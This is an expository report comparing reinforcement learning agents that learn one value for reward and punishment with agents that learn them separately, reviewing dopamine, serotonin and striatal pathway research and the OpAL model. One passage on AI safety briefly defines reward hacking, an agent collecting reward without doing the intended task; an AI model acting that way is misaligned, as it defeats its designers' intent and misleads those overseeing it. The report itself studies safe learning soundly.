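# Separate learned values for reward and punishment in reinforcement learning, and the evidence from brains

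## How reinforcement learning treats reward and punishment as one number

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, which researchers call the agent, acts in an environment such as a maze, a game or a building. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action and receives a number that scores the outcome. Most textbooks call this number the reward, even when it is negative. A designer who wants the agent to avoid collisions makes the number negative when one happens. The agent then learns a single estimate of how well things will go, with rewards and punishments already added together.

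Some researchers in neuroscience and robotics doubt that animals learn by combining reward and punishment into one number. They think brains predict the two through separate systems, and that artificial agents with the same design would make fewer dangerous mistakes while learning. Testing either claim requires defining what is supposed to be separate.

### The basic terms

The state is the information the agent uses to choose an action. For a robot that carries parcels around an office, the state might be its position and battery charge, and the actions might be to move in one of four directions or plug into a charger. A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. It can be partly random, so the robot might turn left at a certain corner nine times out of ten. Researchers often model this setup as a Markov decision process, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal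 Difference Errors* (2026) does. In this process, the next state depends only on the current state, the current action and chance.

Suppose the designer gives the robot +10 for delivering a parcel, -1 for scraping a door frame and -50 for falling down the stairs. If r is the feedback at one step, the reward is its positive part, r+ = max(r, 0), and the punishment is its negative part, r- = min(r, 0), so that r = r+ + r-. A punishment is therefore a number at or below zero, and the word does not imply that the machine suffers. Control engineers use costs instead of rewards (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*), which flips the sign but still leaves one number.

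A robot that looked only at the next number would have no reason to cross an empty corridor to fetch a parcel. Reinforcement learning therefore scores a choice by everything that follows from it, with later feedback counting for less. This total is the return:

G = r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at the start if it comes after 15 steps and 0.84 if it comes after 17, so the agent has a reason to finish sooner. At γ = 0, the agent considers only immediate feedback. One can also interpret 1 − γ as the probability that the interaction ends at the next step. This probability is the same whether the agent is in the middle of a carpet or at the top of the stairs, so discounting alone does not make it careful.

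Because chance affects what happens, the agent can only predict its return. The value of a state, V(s), is the discounted sum of future feedback that the agent predicts if it starts in that state and follows its policy. The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the same prediction for taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards.

### One step of Q-learning

An agent starts with poor value estimates and corrects them from experience. It can wait until the end of an episode and compare the total feedback with its prediction, or it can use temporal-difference learning. As *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains, a temporal-difference agent updates its prediction at every step, using a new estimate that combines the feedback it has just received with its own estimate for the next state. The difference between the new estimate and the old prediction is the prediction error.

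Q-learning, which Watkins and Dayan analysed in 1992, applies the idea to actions. Suppose action a in state s brings feedback r and leads to state s′. The prediction error δ and the update are:

δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α δ

The maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′, so the update is calculated as if the agent will take the best action next. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the estimate.

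Suppose the robot is at a narrow doorway, where going through has a value of 2, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1. It goes through and scrapes the frame, so r = -1. In the next room, the best available action has a value of 10. The prediction error is -1 + 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 6, so the value of going through rises to 2 + 0.1 × 6 = 2.6, even though the robot was punished for it. The update is correct, because the value of the next room far outweighs the punishment, but 2.6 alone doesn't show that there was a punishment.

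Watkins and Dayan showed that, given some assumptions, Q-learning converges on the values of the best possible policy when the agent keeps its estimates in a table. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network replaces the table and is trained to reduce the squared error, but each action still gets one signed number. The convergence result covers only the values the agent ends up with and doesn't limit how often a robot falls down the stairs while learning them.

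### Losses that later gains repay

A single-value learner is an agent that adds reward and punishment together before learning one value. This adding can happen within a single step. For example, a robot that delivers a parcel and scrapes the door frame in the same step receives +9, the sum of the reward for the delivery and the penalty for the scrape. Splitting that +9 into a positive part r+ and a negative part r- gives 9 and 0, which loses the penalty. To keep it, the designer has to send the agent two numbers from the start.

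Reward and punishment are also combined when the learner sums them over time. Suppose one route gives a punishment of 5 at the first step and a reward of 12 at the next, while another gives nothing and then a reward of 5. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the first route is worth -5 + 10.8 = 5.8 and the second 4.5, so a single-value learner with accurate values takes the first route, even though it begins with a loss.

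Designers usually want later rewards to be able to offset early punishments, since many worthwhile tasks begin badly. Richard Sutton's more general reward hypothesis holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a scalar signal, a single number at each step. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton defended a similar view in 2021. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a reply to them, quotes their claim that one number can represent weighted combinations of objectives and an aversion to risk, but argues against relying on it. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) sets out the conditions that goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold.

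*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that a reward function cannot express a goal under which two outcomes cannot be compared or share no common scale. Suppose the designer of a delivery robot believes that no number of delivered parcels makes up for a fall down the stairs. A penalty of -50 for falling does not capture that belief, because with little discounting, six quick deliveries at +10 each outweigh it. A larger penalty only increases the number of deliveries needed to outweigh a fall.

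A more practical difficulty arises when a loss leaves no agent to collect later gains. *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* describes agents that die or accumulate irrecoverable damage before they can benefit from what they explored. A single-value learner can represent such an ending as -50 with nothing after it. But it doesn't know at the outset which action in which state leads there, and plain Q-learning finds out by taking that action. Safety during learning, meaning how much harm an agent suffers or causes while it is still learning, is thus different from the safety of its final behaviour. Mahajan (2025), in *Safe Learning in Humans and Machines*, calls this a fundamental dilemma for animals and machines, because learning from experience involves making mistakes.

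### The two claims

Robotics usually uses a single controller, "with punishments coded as negative rewards", but "some evidence suggests that the brain has a separate system for punishment" (Elfwing and Seymour, 2017). *Parallel Reward and Punishment Control in Humans and Robots* argues that there is also a computational reason to keep reward and punishment predictions separate, because best-case predictions, the kind Q-learning makes, do not always produce the safest behaviour. The paper proposes an algorithm, MaxPain, that learns worst-case predictions in parallel and combines the two when it acts.

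MaxPain is a split-value learner, an agent that learns one value for reward (Q+) and another for punishment (Q-) and combines them when it acts. Such an agent could be safer even if no brain worked that way. Brains could also separate the two values without this separation being useful in an artificial agent. Elfwing and Seymour concede that the brain's arrangement may be due in part to the difficulty of implementing negative quantities in biology. A neuron, for example, cannot fire fewer than zero times a second. If that were the whole explanation, engineers would have no reason to copy the arrangement, since computers store negative numbers as easily as positive ones.

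Part of the interest in copying brains comes from AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from AI systems. In the research roadmap *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) point to humans as generally intelligent agents that explore the world safely. One of their proposals is to work out the brain's reward functions and give the suitable ones to artificial agents. They hope this will make exploration safer and help defend against reward hacking, where an agent collects its reward without doing the task its designer intended.

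Mineault and colleagues also list ways in which the brain's rewards differ from those in textbook reinforcement learning. The brain generates its rewards internally and divides them among drives such as food, water and sleep. Many of these rewards shrink as the animal satisfies the need, and they change over a lifetime. But having several rewards doesn't mean having a separate system for punishment, so the roadmap offers a reason for the inquiry more than evidence for either claim. Mineault and colleagues are also cautious about feasibility, since brain data may not single out one reward function among many candidates. In The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, a roadmap co-author also urges caution, noting that not everything about humans is safe and that engineers can choose what to imitate.

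### Four things that "separate" can mean

The weakest kind of separation is between nerve signals. Neuroscientists link dopamine, a chemical messenger, to prediction errors about reward. Dopamine cells fire slowly at rest, so they have little room to signal a large negative error by firing less. *Serotonin, Inhibition, and Negative Mood* describes a proposal by Daw and colleagues that another messenger, serotonin, signals the negative errors instead. In an idealised version of this scheme, an error of -3 produces no dopamine response and three units of serotonin response. Subtracting the serotonin response from the dopamine response gives -3, the signed error used in Q-learning. Such a brain would have two opponent systems but would still learn a single value.

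*An efficiency framework for valence processing systems inspired by soft cross-wiring* raises the objection that two systems that are near-exact opposites look redundant, and redundancy can be wasteful when resources are limited. They would be less redundant if they learned separate values, with one predicting future reward and the other future punishment. *Avoiding Confusion between Predictors and Inhibitors in Value Function Approximation* (2013) proposes separate values for artificial learners. Both values can follow the same learning rule, and keeping them separate gives the agent more information. For example, a corridor where nothing ever happens and a corridor that brings +10 and -10 both have a net value of 0, but their separate values are (0, 0) and (10, -10).

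The prediction errors also differ. In the table below, each event ends the episode, and the left-hand column shows the agent's prediction.

| Prediction and outcome | Error with one value | Error in the reward value | Error in the punishment value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts +5, gets nothing | -5 | -5 | 0 |
| Predicts nothing, gets -5 | -5 | 0 | -5 |
| Predicts -5, gets nothing | +5 | 0 | +5 |
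| Predicts nothing, gets +5 | +5 | +5 | 0 |

A single-value learner does not distinguish a missing treat from an unexpected shock of the same size, but a split-value learner does. An experiment that compares the two events can therefore tell separate values apart from separate signals. Finding that one group of cells responds to treats and another to shocks is not enough to do so.

Learning separate values for reward (Q+) and punishment (Q-) need not change what the agent does. If both predictions are based on the same future actions, Q+ and Q- add up to the ordinary Q, and an agent that chooses by their sum behaves like a single-value learner. If the two values follow different learning rules, they generally don't add up to the ordinary Q, and the agent's choices can differ from those of a single-value learner. *Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy* (2024) describes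 a punishment module that uses a "min" operator where Q-learning uses a "max", so it bases its predictions on the worst next action instead of the best. The two rules could also differ in step size or discount factor.

Separate influence on action means that predictions of reward and punishment affect behaviour by different routes. Psychologists distinguish instrumental learning, in which an animal learns which actions lead to good outcomes, from Pavlovian learning, in which it learns what a cue predicts. A Pavlovian prediction triggers a built-in response. For example, an animal that hears a tone it associates with shock may freeze, whether or not freezing helps. *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* suggests that Pavlovian reward and punishment systems, working alongside an instrumental one, may be how animals solve the problem of exploring safely. A model of such an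 agent needs a mixing weight, a number that sets how much the reward and punishment systems each influence the choice of action. The instrumental system could still learn a single value for reward and punishment combined, while fear affects behaviour separately.

Separate signals for reward and punishment do not necessarily mean separate learned values. *Roles of dopamine neurons in mediating the prediction error in aversive learning* suggests that crickets use octopamine to signal prediction errors about reward and dopamine to signal those about aversive events. It leaves open whether the two sets of neurons work independently or combine their errors into a single value signal. All evidence on the subject, from animal recordings and drug trials to simulated robots, raises a similar question of whether it supports separate signals, separate values with one learning rule, separate values with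 different rules, or separate influence on action. Improved performance in a robot with two learning rules is not evidence about neurons, nor does finding two nerve signals justify building a learner with separate values.

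## Dopamine and serotonin in animal experiments

The best-studied learning signal in the brain comes from dopamine neurons in the midbrain. Their long fibres, called axons, carry it to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps animals choose actions and learn from the results. When an animal gets an unexpected drop of juice, most of these neurons fire a short burst. If the juice arrives just as predicted, they keep firing at their usual rate, and if it is smaller than predicted or doesn't come, they briefly go quiet. *Updating dopamine reward signals* reports that 75–80% of the neurons respond this way and that the burst lasts less than a fifth of a second. In these three cases, the prediction error in Q-learning is positive, zero and negative, respectively.

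The timing of dopamine responses also matches that of the prediction error. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* reports that if the juice comes late, the neurons pause when it was due and fire when it arrives. In temporal-difference learning, the error moves to an earlier time as the agent learns. *Computational reinforcement learning, reward (and punishment), and dopamine in psychiatric disorders* (Liebenow, Jones and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bell that rings before each reward. The error occurs at the reward at first, and at the bell after learning. Most dopamine neurons likewise respond to cues that predict reward.

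These recordings alone don't show that animals learn from the bursts. Better evidence comes from optogenetics, which uses genetic modification to make chosen neurons respond to light. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* describes how animals will press a lever or return to a place to get their dopamine neurons stimulated, and how they avoid places where light silences those neurons. In another experiment, researchers gave monkeys juice after one image and the same juice plus stimulation after another. Over 20 to 25 repetitions, the monkeys came to prefer the second image.

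### How much a pause can encode

Dopamine neurons fire three to five times a second at rest. At four times a second, a neuron fires 0.8 times on average in a fifth of a second, so it is often silent for that long even at rest. In that time, a burst at triple the resting rate adds 1.6 spikes, while silence removes only 0.8. If a missing treat already silences the neuron, a painful shock cannot reduce its firing any further.

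Liebenow and colleagues conclude that it is unclear how these neurons could distinguish between outcomes that are all worse than a missing reward. They describe a split-value learner, valence-partitioned reinforcement learning, that avoids this problem. The neurons' low firing rate is one of the main arguments for this learner.

In some recordings, dopamine neurons encode worse-than-expected outcomes more weakly than better-than-expected ones. Bayer and Glimcher (2005), in *Midbrain Dopamine Neurons Encode a Quantitative Reward Prediction Error Signal*, recorded single neurons while monkeys learned by trial and error when to make an eye movement for juice. The firing rate tracked the size of the prediction error only when the outcome was better than expected. In a more recent study of rats, *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus*, 13 of 44 neurons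 changed their firing significantly when a reward was unexpected, and 7 did when an expected reward was missing.

But a pause in firing can vary in length as well as depth. If a neuron normally fires four spikes a second, a 0.2-second pause removes 0.8 spikes on average and a 0.6-second pause removes 2.4. Counting spikes in a short fixed window can miss this difference. In 2007 Bayer, Lau and Glimcher analysed firing in monkeys and found that bursts and pauses together represented the prediction error continuously, though nonlinearly.

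*Updating dopamine reward signals* adds that shutting a signal off completely is more noticeable than tripling it, as with the lights in a dim auditorium. Almost all dopamine neurons pause together, which strengthens the effect. The comparison shows that other neurons could detect a pause, but not that they could tell a moderate loss from a severe one. Averaging over many dopamine neurons would help them tell the difference. A thousand of these neurons fire about 800 spikes in a fifth of a second, and a fall to 400 is easy to distinguish from a fall to 100. The low firing rate therefore makes large negative errors hard to encode, but it doesn't prove that the brain needs a second system for them.

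*Midbrain dopamine neurons signal aversion in a reward-context-dependent manner* (2016) also provides direct evidence that some dopamine neurons combine reward and punishment. It reports recordings from mice that smelled odours predicting water, a puff of air to the face, or both. When rewards were scarce, the neurons fired less for the odour that predicted an air puff, and their response to the odour that predicted both reflected the combined value of the two outcomes. When rewards were common, an early burst of firing masked the drop. Experimenters who tested mice only when rewards were common might have concluded that punishment excited the neurons.

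### Dopamine neurons that teach avoidance

Fruit flies have something closer to separate values. The mushroom body, a part of the brain that stores memories of smells, receives dopamine from two main groups of neurons. The PAM group responds mostly to rewards such as sugar, and the PPL1 group mostly to punishments such as electric shock. If experimenters activate PAM neurons while a fly smells an odour, the fly later approaches that odour, as if it had received sugar. If they activate PPL1 neurons instead, the fly later avoids the odour, as if it had been shocked.

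Dopamine from the reward group weakens the odour's link to neurons that drive avoidance, while dopamine from the punishment group weakens its link to neurons that drive approach. A fly that has smelled an odour with both sugar and shock can therefore store the two experiences separately and combine them when it acts. This resembles learning Q+ and Q-, although a memory of one odour paired with one shock is simpler than a discounted sum of future punishments.

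Mice also have dopamine neurons that respond to threat. In *Dopamine neurons projecting to the posterior striatum reinforce avoidance of threatening stimuli*, Menegas, Akiti and colleagues (2018) studied the axons that dopamine neurons send to the tail of the striatum, its rearmost part. Activity in these axons rose with the novelty and intensity of a stimulus but did not encode the value of rewards. After the researchers destroyed these neurons, mice still avoided a new or intense stimulus at first but avoided it less later. In a choice task, mice avoided the option that triggered stimulation of these axons. Stimulation also at least partly restored their avoidance of a familiar object.

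*Double threat in striatal dopamine signaling* (Siciliano, Mills and Tye, 2018), a commentary on the study, proposed that dopamine influences behaviour along at least two axes, value and threat. *Dopamine in the tail of the striatum facilitates avoidance in threat–reward conflicts* (Tsutsui-Kimura, Tian and colleagues, 2025) later examined mice seeking rewards in the presence of a threat, a moving object. The mice failed to get the rewards at first but gradually improved, and dopamine in the tail of the striatum promoted avoidance of the object. Harvard MCB's *Avoid or ignore?* says the result challenges the common association of dopamine with reward.

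However, a threat signal is not necessarily a prediction error about punishment. In *Competing valence-related roles of dopamine in the tail of the striatum*, mice were exposed to one odour that predicted an air puff and another that predicted water. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum responded strongly to the air puff and its odour at first, then less with repeated exposure. When the researchers used light to prevent this decline, the mice adapted less to the air puff and had more trouble learning about the water. According to Hokkaido University's *Beyond threat lies the reward*, the decline caused the mice to shift from avoiding threats to seeking rewards.

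In ordinary temporal-difference learning, the response to an expected air puff should shrink while the response to the odour that predicts it grows. In the tail, both shrank. The mice may have come to mind the air puff less, making it less of a punishment, and they did blink less in anticipation as training went on. Alternatively, the tail may signal a danger the animal hasn't yet got used to. Since the tail responds to novelty, it can be active even when nothing bad has happened.

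Brain regions also do not divide neatly into those for reward and those for threat. *Dopamine in the ventral and tail of striatum* reports experiments in which mice sought water under threat from a "monster" object. Destroying the dopamine neurons that project to the ventral striatum, the lower part of the structure, impaired both the pursuit of distant water and the avoidance of the threat. Recordings showed that dopamine there tracked how fast a mouse approached its current goal, whether water or shelter. Dopamine in the tail of the striatum tracked how close the threat was and which way the mouse was facing relative to it.

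A mouse that reaches shelter expected punishment and got nothing. Only a learner with separate values for reward and punishment distinguishes this from an unexpected reward. Dopamine in the ventral striatum responded similarly to shelter and water, so it looks more like the error of a single-value learner. The tail of the striatum adds information about danger, but this appears to reflect what the mouse currently senses more than a prediction of future harm.

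Dopamine signals differ even between neighbouring parts of the nucleus accumbens, a region of the ventral striatum with an outer shell and an inner core. Technology Networks' *Dopamine signals evolve during learning to avoid harm* reports a 2025 study by Lopez and colleagues in which dopamine signals in two parts of the region encoded distinct aspects of avoidance learning. Neuroscience News' *Your Brain Learns From Fear, Thanks to Dopamine* associates one part of the shell with early learning and the core with longer-term prediction of threats.

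### When dopamine rises and serotonin falls

Serotonin is the other main candidate for a punishment signal. In a study published in Nature in November 2024, Daniel Cardozo Pinto, Robert Malenka and colleagues at Stanford University tested how it interacts with dopamine. Weiler's *Dopamine and serotonin work in opposition to shape learning* describes the two theories they compared. In one, the chemicals cooperate, and dopamine handles short-term rewards while serotonin handles long-term benefits. In the other, they oppose each other, and dopamine promotes action while serotonin promotes patience.

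Earlier tools could not control the dopamine and serotonin systems at once in the same brain region. The Stanford team engineered mice in which it could record and manipulate both types of neuron together, using a different colour of light for each. The team traced the neurons' axons and found that the two systems overlap most densely in the rear of the medial shell of the nucleus accumbens. The mice then learned that a tone and a flashing light predicted a sweet reward. When they consumed it, dopamine release in this region rose and serotonin release fell.

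To test whether these changes mattered for learning, the researchers used light to blunt them. Mice with both changes blunted could not learn the association, according to The Transmitter's *Dopamine ‘gas pedal’ and serotonin ‘brake’ team up to accelerate learning*. Blunting only one weakened their performance. The researchers also artificially raised dopamine and lowered serotonin after a cue. Cardozo Pinto (2023), in *Convergent dopamine and serotonin reward signals govern associative learning*, the doctoral thesis behind the study, reports that the two changes together were enough to make mice learn a new association, but neither was enough alone.

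According to Weiler, mice in the blunting experiment still could not learn when only one of the signals was restored. That is hard to reconcile with The Transmitter's report that blunting a single signal only weakened learning, but Weiler's version fits the experiment with artificial signals better. In both accounts, mice with both signals blunted failed to learn.

To test whether the mice liked these changes, the researchers linked different corners of a box to a rise in dopamine, a drop in serotonin, or both, this time in the core of the nucleus accumbens. The mice preferred the corner linked to both. Blunting both natural responses also made mice drink less sugar water, which Cardozo Pinto takes to mean that they found it less pleasant. If so, the blunting may have slowed learning by making the reward less valuable to the mice, even if the learning process was intact.

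These results show that dopamine and serotonin have opposing effects on learning about reward. They don't show that serotonin encodes a separate value for punishment, because the mice learned only about sugar, not shocks or air puffs. The two signals could still encode a single value together. Liebenow and colleagues expect single-value and split-value models to make the same predictions in experiments that vary only reward, so such experiments cannot distinguish the models.

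The thesis also reports that blunting both responses disrupted learning "without being inherently aversive". This is another reason for doubt, because mice should have disliked the manipulation if extra serotonin and reduced dopamine together amounted to a punishment. Serotonin might counteract reward without being unpleasant.

*Dopamine and serotonin inversely modulate D2 medium spiny neurons* (Cardozo Pinto, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up study of how this opposition works inside the striatum. It compared neurons carrying D1 dopamine receptors, usually said to promote actions, with neurons carrying D2 receptors, usually said to suppress them. Across the striatum, the D2 neurons had more of the serotonin receptor types that excite a cell. In slices of brain tissue, dopamine made D1 neurons more active and D2 neurons less active, while serotonin excited the D2 neurons and had no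 significant effect on the D1 neurons. Drugs that block two of the excitatory serotonin receptors abolished serotonin's effect on the D2 neurons.

In living mice, infusing escitalopram, an antidepressant that raises serotonin, shifted activity from D1 towards D2 neurons. The researchers also disabled one serotonin receptor gene in either D1 or D2 neurons, then gave the mice a small dose of cocaine in a particular place. Cocaine raises both dopamine and serotonin. Disabling the gene in D2 neurons made mice prefer that place more strongly than control mice did, while disabling it in D1 neurons made no difference. Neither change affected how much the mice moved before they received cocaine.

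The experiment identifies a place where the brain could subtract one signal from the other. A D2 neuron that dopamine quiets and serotonin excites responds to the difference between them, which a single-value learner needs. But the D1 neurons responded to dopamine alone, so the two types of neuron together could carry more information than a single net value. The study doesn't show that this additional information concerns punishment, because cocaine and sugar water are both rewards.

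### Serotonin can also rise with reward

Reward can raise serotonin as well as lower it. Spring and Nautiyal (2024), in *Striatal Serotonin Release Signals Reward Value*, measured serotonin in the dorsomedial striatum, above the nucleus accumbens, while mice licked evaporated milk at concentrations from 0 to 100%. Serotonin began to rise about two seconds before the mice drank, and rose more for richer milk. Changing how much the mice wanted the drink, for example by making them thirsty, also changed the response. In a second task, serotonin rose during a sound that predicted milk.

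If serotonin were a general signal of punishment, it should not rise with the value of milk. Both research groups used fluorescent sensors to detect its release, so their results more likely conflict because they measured different regions than because they used different methods. The striatum may receive several serotonin signals with different functions. Ilana Witten, a neuroscientist at Princeton University quoted in The Transmitter, also expects the opposition between dopamine and serotonin to depend on the region. She notes that serotonin's effect in another brain region, the lateral habenula, should promote dopamine activity. Malenka said he would love to have found a general principle but that "deep down, I don't believe that."

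The evidence is mixed even in the nucleus accumbens. Browne, Abela and colleagues (2018) found in *Dorsal raphe serotonin neurons inhibit operant responding for reward* that serotonin neurons reduced how much animals worked for reward through their connections to the ventral tegmental area, a source of dopamine neurons, and not through their connections to the accumbens. The Stanford mice were learning what a cue predicted, while these animals were performing an action for a reward, so serotonin could act by different routes in the two tasks. *An Update on the Role of Serotonin and its Interplay with Dopamine* cites several experiments in which stimulating serotonin neurons had no rewarding effect. In one, stimulation made animals move more slowly without interfering with motivated behaviour.

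The eLife preprint *Striatal dopamine and serotonin release operate largely in parallel* tests in freely moving mice whether serotonin opposes dopamine by preventing its release. Stimulating dopamine neurons raised dopamine in the nucleus accumbens but left serotonin unchanged. Stimulating serotonin neurons strongly raised serotonin but caused no lasting change in dopamine, only a small ripple in time with the light pulses used for stimulation. A review published with the preprint suggests that the ripple might be an artefact of the stimulation.

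These results fit the 2026 circuit study, in which the chemicals have opposite effects on the neurons that receive them, but they don't rule out slower interactions. *Opponency Revisited* (Boureau and Dayan, 2010) describes how serotonin acts on at least 14 types of receptor, some of which reduce dopamine release while others increase it. The preprint measured only short-term effects in two parts of the striatum, and the light made the neurons fire together in a way that may not happen naturally.

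### Punishment or inhibition

Researchers had discussed serotonin as dopamine's opponent since at least the 1980s. In 2002 Daw and colleagues, including Peter Dayan, built a computational model of this idea in which brief changes in dopamine and serotonin signal prediction errors about future reward and future punishment, respectively. In the same model, the slow background level of dopamine tracks average punishment, and that of serotonin tracks average reward. Boureau and Dayan later judged this account untenable. They argued that it was too focused on valence, meaning whether an outcome is good or bad, and neglected whether the animal has to act or hold back.

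Punishment and inhibition are easy to confuse because they usually go together. Animals typically have to approach a reward to get it, and can often avoid a distant danger by staying still. Boureau and Dayan argue that the brain has this link built in, with predictions of reward encouraging action and predictions of punishment inhibiting it. But an animal sometimes has to run to avoid a shock, or wait to receive food. The table shows what serotonin should do in each case if it signals only punishment or only inhibition.

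| What the animal must do | Serotonin as a punishment signal | Serotonin as an inhibition signal |
|---|---|---|
| Approach to get food | Low | Low |
| Wait to get food | Low | High |
| Run to avoid a shock | High | Low |
| Stay still to avoid a shock | High | High |

The two explanations differ only in their predictions for waiting for food and running from a shock. In the 2024 Stanford experiment, mice consumed a sweet reward after a cue. This most resembles the first row, where both explanations predict low serotonin, so the results are compatible with the idea that serotonin inhibits behaviour and has no special role in punishment.

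The evidence Boureau and Dayan reviewed for the other cases favours a role for serotonin in inhibition more than in punishment. Serotonin helps animals withhold responses when the outcome is a reward, and it helps end feeding once an animal is full. Reducing serotonin seems to make animals better at learning to act to avoid harm. If serotonin were the signal they used to learn about punishment, reducing it should make them worse. Mice genetically engineered to lack brain serotonin also learn to fear a place more strongly than normal mice do.

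Some evidence links serotonin to punishment. Serotonin neurons can fire in response to pain, and inescapable shock activates many of them. Most experiments that reduced serotonin changed its background level over a long period, which might have little effect on brief signals or even strengthen them. Boureau and Dayan therefore leave open whether serotonin has a role in punishment as well as inhibition.

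Dopamine raises the opposite problem, since animals need it to learn some responses to punishment. Boureau and Dayan explain this by treating safety as a reward. An animal that expects a shock worth -5 but gets 0 by escaping has done 5 better than expected, so a dopamine burst can reinforce the escape. They add that the relief should not outweigh the punishment, or animals would seek out danger just to escape it.

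This explanation accounts for how an animal learns to escape, but not for how it learns that the danger is bad. Rats on drugs that block dopamine fail to learn to escape a shock after a warning cue. In later tests without the drug or further shocks, they slowly begin to make the escape response, so they must have learned that the cue was bad while dopamine was blocked. This is some of the best evidence from these experiments that animals can learn about punishment without the usual dopamine signal, but it doesn't show that they use serotonin instead. Results in people are no simpler. In 2013, Guitart-Masip and colleagues reported "differential, but not opponent" effects of drugs acting on the dopamine and serotonin systems.

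## Separate cell groups in the striatum and amygdala

Even if dopamine carries only one signed prediction error, the neurons that receive it could store reward and punishment separately. The best-known proposal of this kind concerns the D1 and D2 neurons, which make up most of the striatum. Their signals take different routes through the basal ganglia, a group of deep brain structures that includes the striatum. *Learning Reward Uncertainty in the Basal Ganglia* (2016) describes how the output structures of this group inhibit the thalamus, a relay station that helps start movements. D1 neurons inhibit the output structures through the direct pathway, and this frees the thalamus and makes movement easier. D2 neurons reach the output structures through the longer indirect pathway, and their activity makes movement harder.

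Dopamine also affects learning in the two groups in opposite ways. Active inputs to a D1 neuron grow stronger when dopamine rises, and active inputs to a D2 neuron grow stronger when it falls. A burst of dopamine after a good outcome should therefore make an action easier to start next time, and a pause after a bad outcome should make the action easier to suppress.

Experiments that use light to stimulate neurons support this picture. *Opponent Actor Learning (OpAL)* (Collins and Frank, 2014) describes one in which Kravitz and colleagues stimulated D1 or D2 neurons just after an animal chose an action. Animals repeated actions followed by D1 stimulation and avoided those followed by D2 stimulation, even when drugs blocked dopamine. Tai and colleagues stimulated the neurons during the choice instead. D1 stimulation made animals choose as if an action had become more valuable, and D2 stimulation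 as if it had become less valuable. Both results are compatible with two stored values, but also with a single value that one group of neurons can raise and the other can lower.

### The opponent actor learning model

Collins and Frank based a learning algorithm, opponent actor learning (OpAL), on the two pathways. It has a critic, which predicts how good an outcome will be, and an actor, which chooses actions. The critic works like the single-value learner described earlier, except that it considers only the immediate outcome, so its prediction error is δ = r − V.

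The actor keeps two positive weights for each action. G, for Go, stands for the strength of the inputs to D1 neurons, and N, for NoGo, for the strength of the inputs to D2 neurons. After each outcome, the model updates both weights of the chosen action:

G ← G + αG G δ

N ← N − αN N δ

Suppose both weights start at 1 and both learning rates are 0.1. An outcome that is 1 better than predicted raises G to 1.1 and lowers N to 0.9. An outcome that is 1 worse than predicted does the reverse.

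Each change is proportional to the current weight, much as learning in biological synapses depends partly on how active the receiving neuron is. The changes therefore compound. Ten positive errors of 1 in a row take G to 2.6 and N to 0.35, and twenty take them to 6.7 and 0.12. The two histories differ by about 4 in G but only 0.2 in N. With negative errors, the difference would be larger in N. G is therefore more useful for distinguishing among the better actions, and N among the worse ones.

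To choose, the model gives each action a score and picks actions with higher scores more often:

Act = βG G − βN N

The numbers βG and βN set how much the two weights count. Jaskir and Frank (2023), in *On the normative advantages of dopamine and striatal opponency*, write them as β(1 + ρ) and β(1 − ρ), where ρ represents the level of dopamine at the moment of choice and β sets how strongly the scores determine the choice. In this report's terms, ρ is a mixing weight. The table shows its effect on two actions when β = 1. Action A (G = 1.5, N = 0.6) has a larger benefit and a larger cost than action B (G = 1.2, N = 0.4).

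| Dopamine at choice | Score of A | Score of B | Favoured action |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (ρ = 0.5) | 1.95 | 1.60 | A |
| Balanced (ρ = 0) | 0.90 | 0.80 | A |
| Low (ρ = −0.5) | −0.15 | 0.00 | B |

The model's learned values are the same in every row, so OpAL can explain why dopamine can change choices after learning is over. For example, animals that have lost dopamine shift from high-cost, high-benefit options to low-cost, low-benefit ones. According to *A Dual Role Hypothesis of the Cortico-Basal-Ganglia Pathways* (2019), in OpAL this happens because D1 neurons represent benefits more weakly and D2 neurons exaggerate costs.

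Jaskir and Frank point out that when ρ = 0, the model effectively reduces to one with a single actor, so having two sets of weights matters only if dopamine makes one count more than the other. In their extended model, OpAL*, ρ rises when the agent has been rewarded more than half the time and falls when it has been rewarded less than half the time. The agent therefore relies on G where rewards are common and on N where they are rare. In their simulations, this helped most when rewards were rare and there were many actions to choose from.

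### What the NoGo weight stores

The same prediction error trains both the G and N weights, and it comes from a critic that has already combined reward and punishment. A missing treat and an equally bad shock therefore raise N by the same amount, so G and N are not equivalent to Q+ and Q-. Jaskir and Frank describe what N represents as "cost (or disappointment)".

Gains and losses that cancel out also leave no lasting record in the weights. Suppose an action alternately brings +1 and -1 while the critic's prediction stays at 0. With the learning rates above, each pair of outcomes multiplies both weights by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so after 100 pairs both have fallen from 1 to about 0.37. If a second action never brings anything, both of its weights stay at 1. OpAL would therefore assign less benefit and less cost to the first action than to the second, whereas a split-value learner would assign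 it more of both. Jaskir and Frank acknowledge that the weights in the original OpAL eventually decay to zero. OpAL* stabilises them by lowering the learning rates as the agent becomes more certain and by rescaling the prediction error, but it still trains both weights on one signed error.

*Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration* (Wang, Lak and colleagues, 2024) uses a different learning rule for the same two pathways. A positive error raises G by more than it lowers N, and a negative error raises N by more than it lowers G. Half the difference between G and N then tracks the mean reward, and half their sum tracks the spread, which is the average distance from the mean. In an idealised version, an action that brings +10 or -10 with equal probability has a mean of 0 and a spread of 10, so G and N both settle at 10. For an action that brings nothing,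 both are 0.

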